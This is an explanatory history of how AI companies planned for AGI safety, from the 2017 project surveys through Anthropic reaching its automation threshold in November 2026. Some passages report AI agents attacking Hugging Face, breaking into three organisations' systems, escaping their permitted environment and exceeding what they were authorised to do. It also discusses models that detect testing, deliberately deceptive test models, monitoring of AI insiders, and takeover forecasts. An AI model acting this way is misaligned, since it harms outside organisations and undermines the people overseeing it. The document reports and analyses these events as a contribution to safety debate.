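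A second meeting in May 2026 led to a revised agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In 2025 the participants had written that AI systems were becoming more able to undermine human control, but not yet enough for people to lose it. A year later the contributors called such abilities and behaviour "a major challenge to safety testing in practice", partly because models could sometimes tell when someone was testing them. They also added a fourth main research area, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because efforts to prevent them had left gaps.

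The contributors added that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They concluded that better methods would not be enough unless developers had stronger incentives to use them and someone held them to account if they did not.

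## What the companies building AGI planned, 2014 to early 2026

Most of the researchers who signed agendas and voted on principles did not work for the companies that might build human-level AI. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, set out to find everybody openly trying to build it. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) counted 45 projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) searched more widely, found 72, and sorted the projects in both surveys by what each had published about safety.

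| Engagement with AGI safety | The 45 projects found in 2017 | The 72 projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Had people working on it | 13 | 18 |
| Acknowledged the issue but did no dedicated work | 4 | 12 |
| Dismissed the concern | 2 | 4 |
| Had published too little to tell | 26 | 38 |

Only a quarter of the 72 projects in 2020 were visibly working on safety. But 30 of the 72 had about five full-time staff or fewer, and many of those were probably never going to build anything dangerous. In that figure, a hobbyist's software project counts the same as DeepMind or OpenAI, which were two of the four largest projects and collaborated on safety research. Baum had also found academic projects less likely than corporate ones to work on safety. By 2020 that difference was small, at least if one includes projects that merely acknowledged the issue. Of the 42 purely corporate projects, 19 worked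 on safety or acknowledged the issue, as did 5 of the 13 purely academic ones.

### DeepMind's ethics board

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, newspapers reported that DeepMind's founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Hal Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, that the two companies had signed a confidential agreement under which the board would control DeepMind's AGI technology if DeepMind ever created it.

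If Hodson is right, DeepMind had part of a plan four years before OpenAI published its Charter. The agreement would put a named body in charge if DeepMind succeeded in building AGI. But Google never published a list of the board's members, and outsiders could not find out what the board would count as AGI or what it would do with AGI. Elon Musk hosted a meeting of a safety council at SpaceX in 2015 and concluded that the council was worthless, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of him. The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating for more independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Google owned the computers and paid the staff, so a board without strong legal powers would have struggled to keep AGI from Google.

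### The promise to stop competing

Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, partly because they did not want Google to control AGI. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that companies close to AGI might race each other and leave no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

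No other leading company promised to give up so much. However, OpenAI would itself decide whether a rival shared its values, how likely the rival was to succeed, and whether OpenAI was just as close. If the rival put its own chance of success at 60% and OpenAI put it at 40%, nobody else would have the authority under the Charter to settle the disagreement. OpenAI intended to work out the details with each rival when the time came, when both companies would have the most to lose.

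In March 2025 Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. OpenAI did not step aside, though it could have said that it doubted the forecast or was equally close without breaking the promise in its Charter. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI had dropped the promise when Altman left it out of a new statement of principles in April 2026, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June.

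### Planning for AGI and beyond

OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, three months after releasing ChatGPT. Its main proposal was to release increasingly capable systems and learn from each. This would give people time to adapt, and OpenAI hoped it would avoid situations with only one chance to get things right. That is a sensible response to Wiener's fear of machines whose mistakes nobody can correct, if weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones. Bostrom's treacherous turn is a case in which they would not. Releases also encourage rivals to hurry, as Google did after ChatGPT.

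OpenAI also described several ways to slow down. It wanted independent audits before new releases, and public standards for when to stop a training run or withdraw a model. It thought that "at some point" developers might need an independent review before training a system, and the most advanced projects might have to agree to limit the growth of their computing power. It expected projects would have to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures". It didn't say how to recognise such a juncture or when the standards would be written.

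OpenAI's firmest safeguards were in its corporate structure. A nonprofit governed the company and could override its commercial interests, and a cap on investors' returns reduced the incentive to take risks for profit. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had not acted on a measured danger from a particular model, but its legal power proved of little use when employees and investors united against it.

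OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the word "safely" disappeared from the mission statement when the company restructured. The loss of the cap matters more, because a mission statement is poor evidence of how a company behaves.

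OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, were evidently able to design a procedure for recognising AGI when revenue depended on it. Their contract restricted Microsoft's rights to technology developed after OpenAI's board declared AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration.

### A machine to do the alignment research

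OpenAI came much closer to a plan in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it admitted that it had no way to control a superintelligent system, which it thought could arrive within the decade. People train today's models by rating their answers, and nobody can reliably rate work they do not understand. A new team under Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would try to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

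The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then use many copies of it to work out how to align something smarter. The plan had four steps:

1. Train the system on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping them to spot mistakes.
2. Search the system's behaviour and internal workings for signs that it is misaligned.
3. Deliberately train some deceptive models, and check that these methods catch them.
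4. Give the system alignment research to do, including how to align its own successor, and repeat.

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said he wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques would work, to have the automated researcher mostly finished by mid-2026, and to solve the problem by mid-2027. For the third step, he suggested training a model to pursue a harmless secret goal, such as running a computer command that does nothing. The team could then measure how well the model hid its intentions without creating one that would be dangerous if it succeeded.

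Good's hope that an ultraintelligent machine would tell us how to control it was circular, and Filan raised a similar objection to Leike's plan. A system that can solve alignment has to be creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI systems deceive people. Filan asked what would be left for such a system to solve if researchers could already make it trustworthy. Leike replied that they could give it small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, and check each result. He said it would not need long-term goals of its own, and that the harder problems would come later, with systems far above human level. His answer makes Good's idea less circular, because people would start with a machine whose work they could still check. But how much the plan speeds up research depends on how much checking the work needs. If the system did 99% of the work instantly,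 the same people could do 100 times as much research. If checking its results took a tenth of the time that the research used to take, they could do at most ten times as much.

An automated researcher could also speed up work on AI capabilities. Leike thought alignment would benefit more because fewer people worked on it. If a company has 1,000 people working on capabilities and 100 on alignment, adding 1,000 automated researchers to each group reduces the ratio from 10:1 to less than 2:1. But if the company divides the automated researchers in the same proportion as its staff, the ratio stays at 10:1. Leike said that recruiting AI only requires buying more chips. The promised fifth of computing power was therefore essential to the plan, because it would determine how many automated researchers worked on safety.

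Superalignment had steps, leaders, a budget and a deadline, but OpenAI never specified what would happen if the team missed the deadline. Leike said they would have to tell the public, and might then look for more time or change their approach. He could imagine a situation where releasing a new model might be worth a billion dollars a week, a few experts were still worried, and each week of inconclusive tests made waiting harder to defend. He hoped to avoid this by getting much better at measuring alignment, but he did not describe a rule for withholding the model if the measurements were still unclear.

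### How the programme ended

In December 2023 the team published an experiment in which a weak model supervised a strong one, as people might one day have to supervise a superhuman machine. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model at about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, the resulting model performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, much better than its supervisor but worse than GPT-4 could do when trained on correct answers. The result was encouraging, but the supervisor's mistakes were unintentional, and the experiment did not test a strong model that tried to exploit them.

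OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Leike had resigned, writing that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He wanted much more effort to go into preparing for the next generations of models, according to Silicon Republic. Sutskever left the same week but made no such complaint. According to Fortune (2024), he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial".

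Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never got close to the promised share. Executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the last year. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares, and they disagreed about whether the trouble began before or after the board fired Altman. But Leike made the same complaint under his own name, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team got only 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

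The company said it was spreading the work across its research teams. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) notes that Google and Meta had made similar changes, and that critics thought a separate team was better able to secure resources. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike in a statement reproduced in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. They wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI, that they preferred to learn from testing real systems, and that they would accept release delays if systems did not meet their safety bar.

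Changing a research programme for a better idea is reasonable, and experience with real systems is useful, but OpenAI did not replace the deadline. The lack of a dedicated team or budget also made it much harder for anyone to tell whether the company was keeping its promise. By August, Fortune had listed eight more departures, including that of co-founder John Schulman. That October, Miles Brundage, who had reviewed Bostrom's book in 2015, left his job advising OpenAI on its readiness for AGI. He wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready.

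### How a frontier safety framework works

By then the companies were also relying on frontier safety frameworks, published policies that tie a company's safeguards to the measured capabilities of its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic based its safety levels on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs, so the idea resembles the geneticists' guidelines of 1976.

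In March 2025, Anthropic adopted a version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in which one threshold concerns the use of AI to do the research that produces the next AI systems.

1. **Threshold.** A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely.
2. **Evaluation.** Anthropic gives each new leading model research and engineering tasks, and also asks its staff what the model can do. In November 2025 it surveyed 18 employees about Claude Opus 4.5, and none of them thought the model could replace a junior researcher.
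3. **Safeguard.** If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic has to protect it against theft by most attackers. It also has to explain in writing how the model might pursue goals of its own and how the company has reduced that risk to an acceptable level.
4. **Pause.** If Anthropic cannot meet these requirements, even with temporary measures, it restricts the model and stops training more capable ones until it can.

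The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The document comes closer than any earlier one in this history to a plan for when a company's system matches its own research staff.

Whether a company has to pause depends on how early it notices the danger. If better security takes 18 months to build and tests reveal the danger 12 months ahead, the company must stop for six months, but with two years' warning it would not have to stop. A company that wants to avoid pausing should therefore start work on safeguards well before a model needs them. But it can also avoid pausing by setting a high threshold or interpreting doubtful results generously, and the people who make these decisions work for the company, which would lose money by pausing.

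Companies also made exceptions for competition. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish and follow a framework, but they may still change it.

### Anthropic drops the pledge to pause

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models, though the more recent of them allowed it to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. The company promised to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and, every few months, a report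 on the risks of its models, with outside review of the reports in some cases. It would consider delaying development if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. Tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not introduced the regulation it had hoped would bind everyone. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against theft by a major state, were probably beyond any single company. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone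 if Anthropic alone stopped training models.

Some invented numbers show when this argument works. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build AGI first, and the careless company's system would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the careful company pauses to finish its safeguards, its system's risk falls to 5%, but its chance of being first falls from 50% to 10%. The overall risk is then 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.5%. If it continues without the safeguards, the overall risk is the average of its system's risk and 20%, which is below 18.5% only if its system's risk is below 17%. So continuing is better if the company would still be clearly safer than its rival without the safeguards it had considered necessary. That may be true of Anthropic, but any company in a race has a strong incentive to believe it about itself, and if they all do, none will pause.

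The calculation also assumes that a pause would not influence anyone else. One purpose of the original pledge was to encourage rivals and governments to adopt similar rules. The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time that the change was understandable but a bad sign, because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He welcomed the plan to publish more, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger might grow gradually, with no moment at which anyone raised the alarm.

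Anthropic was at least open about the change, and keeping a pledge it did not expect to honor would have been misleading. But its third reason is hard to reconcile with how it had presented the policy, because a commitment to stop if safeguards are not ready matters most when the safeguards turn out to be too difficult. In 2018, OpenAI had responded to the same fear of a race by promising to drop out of it, which Anthropic declined to do in 2026.

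### Google DeepMind's approach

Google DeepMind published its most detailed account of AGI safety in April 2025. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper of about 145 pages, Rohin Shah and colleagues consider systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They divide the risks into four classes:

- **Misuse:** a person uses the system to do harm that its developer does not want, such as attacking a power station's computers.
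- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly does something its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system does harm without realising it, for example by overloading a power line that it does not know needs repair.
- **Structural risks:** many people and systems interact in a harmful way, though no single one of them is at fault.

Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment because they think ordinary testing and gradual release can deal with most mistakes, and that structural risks need new norms and institutions more than engineering. They propose two defences against misalignment. Developers should try to train a system to have the right goals, with AI systems helping people to judge its work. They should also monitor and restrict the system as if it were an untrustworthy employee, in case the training fails.

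Google DeepMind's 2025 paper "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" is based on five assumptions. The first is that AI will continue to develop through roughly today's methods, and the second is that it is not limited to human ability. The third is that nobody knows when powerful systems will arrive, but 2030 is plausible, so safeguards should be ready to use at short notice. The fourth is that automating AI research might accelerate progress. The fifth is that capabilities will not jump suddenly relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them.

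The last assumption allows developers to test safeguards on one system before building a slightly stronger one. It offers less protection than it seems to, because it is about how smoothly capabilities rise with effort, not with time. If automated researchers do ten months' work in one month, the assumption may still hold, but people have a tenth as long to react. Anyone who relies on it would need a way to slow down when that happens.

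Most of the paper is a research agenda, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of its problems are unsolved. They do not settle who would decide whether the two lines of defence were good enough, or what Google would do if a competitor were about to build AGI without those defences. They also leave structural risks to others, and so do not address the pressure that led Anthropic to give up its pledge. Some critics objected to the paper's premise. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told TechCrunch that AGI was too poorly defined to evaluate scientifically.

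### Grading the plans

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2015 open letter, began grading the companies in December 2024. For its *AI Safety Index*, it collects public documents and sends each company a questionnaire. A panel of independent experts reads this evidence and gives each company a letter grade in six areas. One area, "existential safety", covers whether a company that intends to build human-level or superhuman AI has a credible strategy for keeping it under control.

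In the summer 2025 edition, no company got more than a D for existential safety. One reviewer said that none of them had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan". The next edition came out that December, before Anthropic's rewrite, and covered eight companies and 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+, but again no company got more than a D for existential safety. An overall grade can hide this weakness, because a company with a B in five areas and a D in the sixth would average a B−, even if the sixth was the only one that mattered once the company built AGI.

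There are good reasons to be cautious about these grades. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, and several of the reviewers had long argued that the companies were unprepared. Russell is one of them, so the index is not independent evidence for his complaint about the field. The reviewers can grade only what they see, which favours companies that publish a lot. Google DeepMind complained that the summer edition left out some of its safety work. The reviewers must also decide how much a good research paper makes up for a missing procedure, and another panel might decide differently.

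The standard may also be impossible to meet. When the December edition came out, Russell said he wanted proof that the annual risk of losing control was below one in 100 million, as for nuclear reactors. Engineers can estimate that figure for a reactor because they understand its parts and know how often those parts fail. Nobody can do this for a large neural network, so no company could have satisfied him. Even without such proof, a company could have earned a better grade for planning by publishing what evidence would make it stop, who outside the company would check that evidence, and what it would do if its rivals carried on.

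## How the plans fared when AI began to do AI research, 2026

When Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, nobody could measure whether machines were speeding up the work of building better machines. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published figures on how much of their own research AI systems were doing. Two months later Anthropic decided that it had reached a threshold in its safety policy for AI systems doing AI research, so people could see how a company responds when the conditions in its own plan are met.

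### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" while people supervise rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The company used its own models to rate the work, so mistakes in the ratings are hard for outsiders to find.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days each. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in on more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes it as saying it is "making strong progress".

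Anthropic measured a share of work and OpenAI a level of ability, so the figures cannot show which company is ahead. They also don't show whether research has sped up. If Claude leads a quarter of the work but takes as long as people did, progress is no faster. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, but that figure doesn't show whether research has sped up either. Both companies were also assessing their own progress while trying to attract investors.

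In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on its employees' impressions. After reviewing a risk report from February, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. The staff survey was small, and earlier research by METR had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

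### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic then let METR look at its internal data. METR's researchers worked on the project from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw test results for unreleased models, as well as figures on training and computing power, and held about 15 interviews with key staff.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* appeared on 5 November 2026, and the blogger thezvi reproduces its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated that progress overall had become about twice as fast, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster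 growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that share applies to the 1.9 figure, the pace without AI would have risen only to about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's pace. The two figures could both be right. If a project used to take 12 weeks of work and 12 weeks of waiting for experiments to run, and an employee can now do the work 12 times as fast, the project takes 13 weeks instead of 24, so it finishes a little less than twice as fast.

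METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That fear is reasonable, but without the evidence the public has to trust METR's judgement.

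Even if METR is right, the pace could double once and then hold steady, which would not be an intelligence explosion. METR was told that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, although there were signs that AI would soon do more of the work alone. By late 2026, there was good evidence that the first part of Good's process was happening at one company, but much weaker evidence about whether the process would reinforce itself.

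### Pauses, pledges and an accord

The companies began responding before METR's report came out. In June, Anthropic wanted AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their successors, according to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In July, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on their own initiative, not as a step in any company's framework.

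Accidents prompted the pauses that followed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and at the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent went beyond its permitted environment, and OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and using its most capable models with tools.

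The companies mostly improvised these pauses. OpenAI had never said how to recognise the "critical junctures" at which it expected developers to slow down. The frontier safety frameworks relied on tests, whereas the companies were now reacting to what their models had actually done. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, which suggests the old ones had not been enough.

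On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* summarises its three stages: independent evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination among laboratories in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with the rest of the world, including China. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

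Embedded evaluators had some basis in earlier plans. OpenAI had called for independent audits in 2023, and Anthropic's policy of February 2026 provided for outside review of some risk reports. But a reviewer who reads only the finished report can miss what the company left out, which an evaluator working inside the company could notice. The other two stages depended on rivals and governments that had made no such commitment.

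OpenAI also called for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to make them. The developer has to show why the system is safe, even if testers have found no problem. For an AI agent, the argument might be that it cannot reach outside systems, that monitors would catch it if it did, and that staff could then stop it in time, with separate evidence for each claim. The summer's incidents show why this is useful, since companies had assumed that their test environments would contain the agents. They also show the method's limits, because a well-organised argument can still rest on a false assumption.

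At the end of September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what people had authorised it to do. Of all these responses, this one best fits an earlier promise, made by Altman and Brockman in 2024, to accept delays if a system did not meet their safety bar. They had not published that bar, so outsiders could learn that a model had failed only after OpenAI had decided how to respond.

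On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. In 2016 a White House committee had recommended that officials watch for signs of general AI, but it did not decide how they should respond to them. The government improvised the 2026 accord and left most of the work to the companies.

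### Anthropic reaches its threshold

The clearest test of an existing plan came in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces that test through Anthropic's safety policy and the documents the company filed before going public.

After its February 2026 rewrite, the policy gave two ways to reach the threshold for AI research automation. One was a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other was an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress, meaning as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. Automation had to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend had to seem likely to bring further acceleration.

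In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The uncertainty in METR's later estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little, and a company that waits for a measurement to pass exactly 2 is basing its decision on noise.

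Anthropic's filings show how quickly its position changed:

- On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

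A day before the last filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since one concerned a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Deciding based on expectations is also sensible, because test results can prove that research has sped up only after the research is done. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them, so nobody outside the company could check the forecast. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

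The policy did specify Anthropic's next steps. The company planned to record critical development work and use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems. It also planned to pursue ambitious security research and to check its models' alignment systematically, including by studying their internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. It would describe the results in risk reports.

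This is a full plan, with a trigger and steps to follow, and Anthropic invoked it before the danger was obvious. But none of the steps required the company to slow down. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause nine months before it concluded that AI was about to double the pace of its research.

### Fourteen days

Amodei slowed down a little on his own initiative. On 30 November he published a second essay, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises. Anthropic had delayed starting its next model's main training from November to January, and would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not good enough by then. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over 100 more. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to fix more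 than 18,000 security issues, and that Amodei said no incident had caused the delay.

Amodei also announced an experiment. For 14 days after training a model more capable than any before it, Anthropic would not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. The company could still use it for safety and security research if it judged this safe. Amodei wanted the law to require a longer wait of about 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

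A fixed wait would rule out the most extreme form of Good's explosion, in which an endless series of generations fits into a few years, because a thousand generations would need a thousand waits. How much the rule slows things down depends on its length:

| Waiting period | Most generations possible in a year, if each must help to build the next | Total waiting time over six generations |
|---|---|---|
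| None | No limit | None |
| 14 days | 26 | 84 days |
| 60 days | 6 | 360 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 540 days |

Companies now need months to train a new model, so a limit of 26 generations a year would hardly affect them. Anthropic can also keep using its previous model for capability research during the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations would be enough to reach a dangerous level, and says the offer is so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. If he is right about the danger, the industry should stop. But Amodei called the wait only "a first small step", and a company that has never tried such a rule may learn something from a short wait.

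The legislation Amodei proposed goes much further than anything Anthropic promised. Companies would have to assess risks before they trained a new leading model or used it internally, not only before they released it. Officials could block training or use if a model posed unacceptable risks or its safeguards did not match its abilities. Someone outside the company could then stop it, as the NIH could stop the geneticists it funded. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, objects mainly to the premise that the right choices can make the risks very small, which the blogger thinks Amodei asserts more than he argues.

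### The autumn's warnings

Outside the companies' official statements, the warnings became more urgent. In September Hinton and Bengio published a paper on the pace of AI development with people from the leading companies, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, some of its tentative extrapolations suggested that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Pachocki and Clark were describing work at their own companies, so they knew more about it than most forecasters but also had more reason to believe it would succeed.

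Several forecasters then brought their dates forward because of METR's report. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had given about 2030 as his median date for an AI system that surpasses people at AI research. According to thezvi, he moved it to 2027 and feared that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Paul Christiano, who once led work on alignment at OpenAI, gave three days of talks in November. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said progress could soon become very rapid and AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. He wanted developers to pause until alignment and security were much better.

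Dates like these depend heavily on how fast research goes, which is uncertain. If a superhuman AI researcher is four years away at the old pace, it is about three years away at 1.3 times that pace, the low end of what METR thought plausible. At three times the pace it is 16 months away, and further acceleration would bring it sooner. Even thezvi, who is deeply pessimistic, thought some people were overreacting and put the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50%. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" also observed that some people use "losing control" to mean human extinction, while others use it to mean a gradual loss of influence.

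On 22 November Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that what people did over the next year would matter greatly. According to Common Dreams, he was responding to an Anthropic mathematician's unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Wang thought the industry should question whether superintelligence was inevitable and depart from its "default path".

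Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of this but pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it. Russell had complained that people accept the argument and then go back to work, and the same complaint applies to Wang's post. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a cosmologist, saw no risk that superintelligence was coming and thought the danger lay in the people who controlled the technology. METR's findings do not refute her, since a company can improve its models twice as fast without getting near superintelligence. But they make it harder to dismiss warnings about superintelligence as just salesmanship, because an outside organisation had seen some of the evidence.

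### Whether to hand decisions to AI

Wang also wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Three days later, on 25 November, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic expected and wanted something like this. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarizes the claim that some employees associated with Amodei agreed people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Axios relied on unnamed sources, but it also described an old company slide, which Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) quotes as describing a future "utopia ruled by god in a box".

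Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to attribute this view to him. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always claimed it decides faster and better than democracy, and that the case against them "applies word for word against governance by AI". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

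Amodei's critics could point to his earlier remarks. According to The Straits Times, he predicted in late 2024 that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order people around. In February 2026 he said that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The first remark was a prediction, not a recommendation, and the second could refer to tasks such as driving. In his reply, Amodei opposed letting AI govern but had mixed views on letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program.

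This distinction is clear for cars but much less clear for AI research. Suppose that Claude designs its own successor and writes a report on whether the successor is safe. If Anthropic's managers approve the report without being able to check it, they formally make the decision, but Claude's judgement determines it, without anyone having voted to let AI govern anything. Amodei accepts part of this point. In his full statement, most of which thezvi reproduces, he wrote that people may be unable to trust an AI system's work on alignment. He also repeated that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models "without meaningful human supervision or understanding", but he did not say how much supervision would be meaningful.

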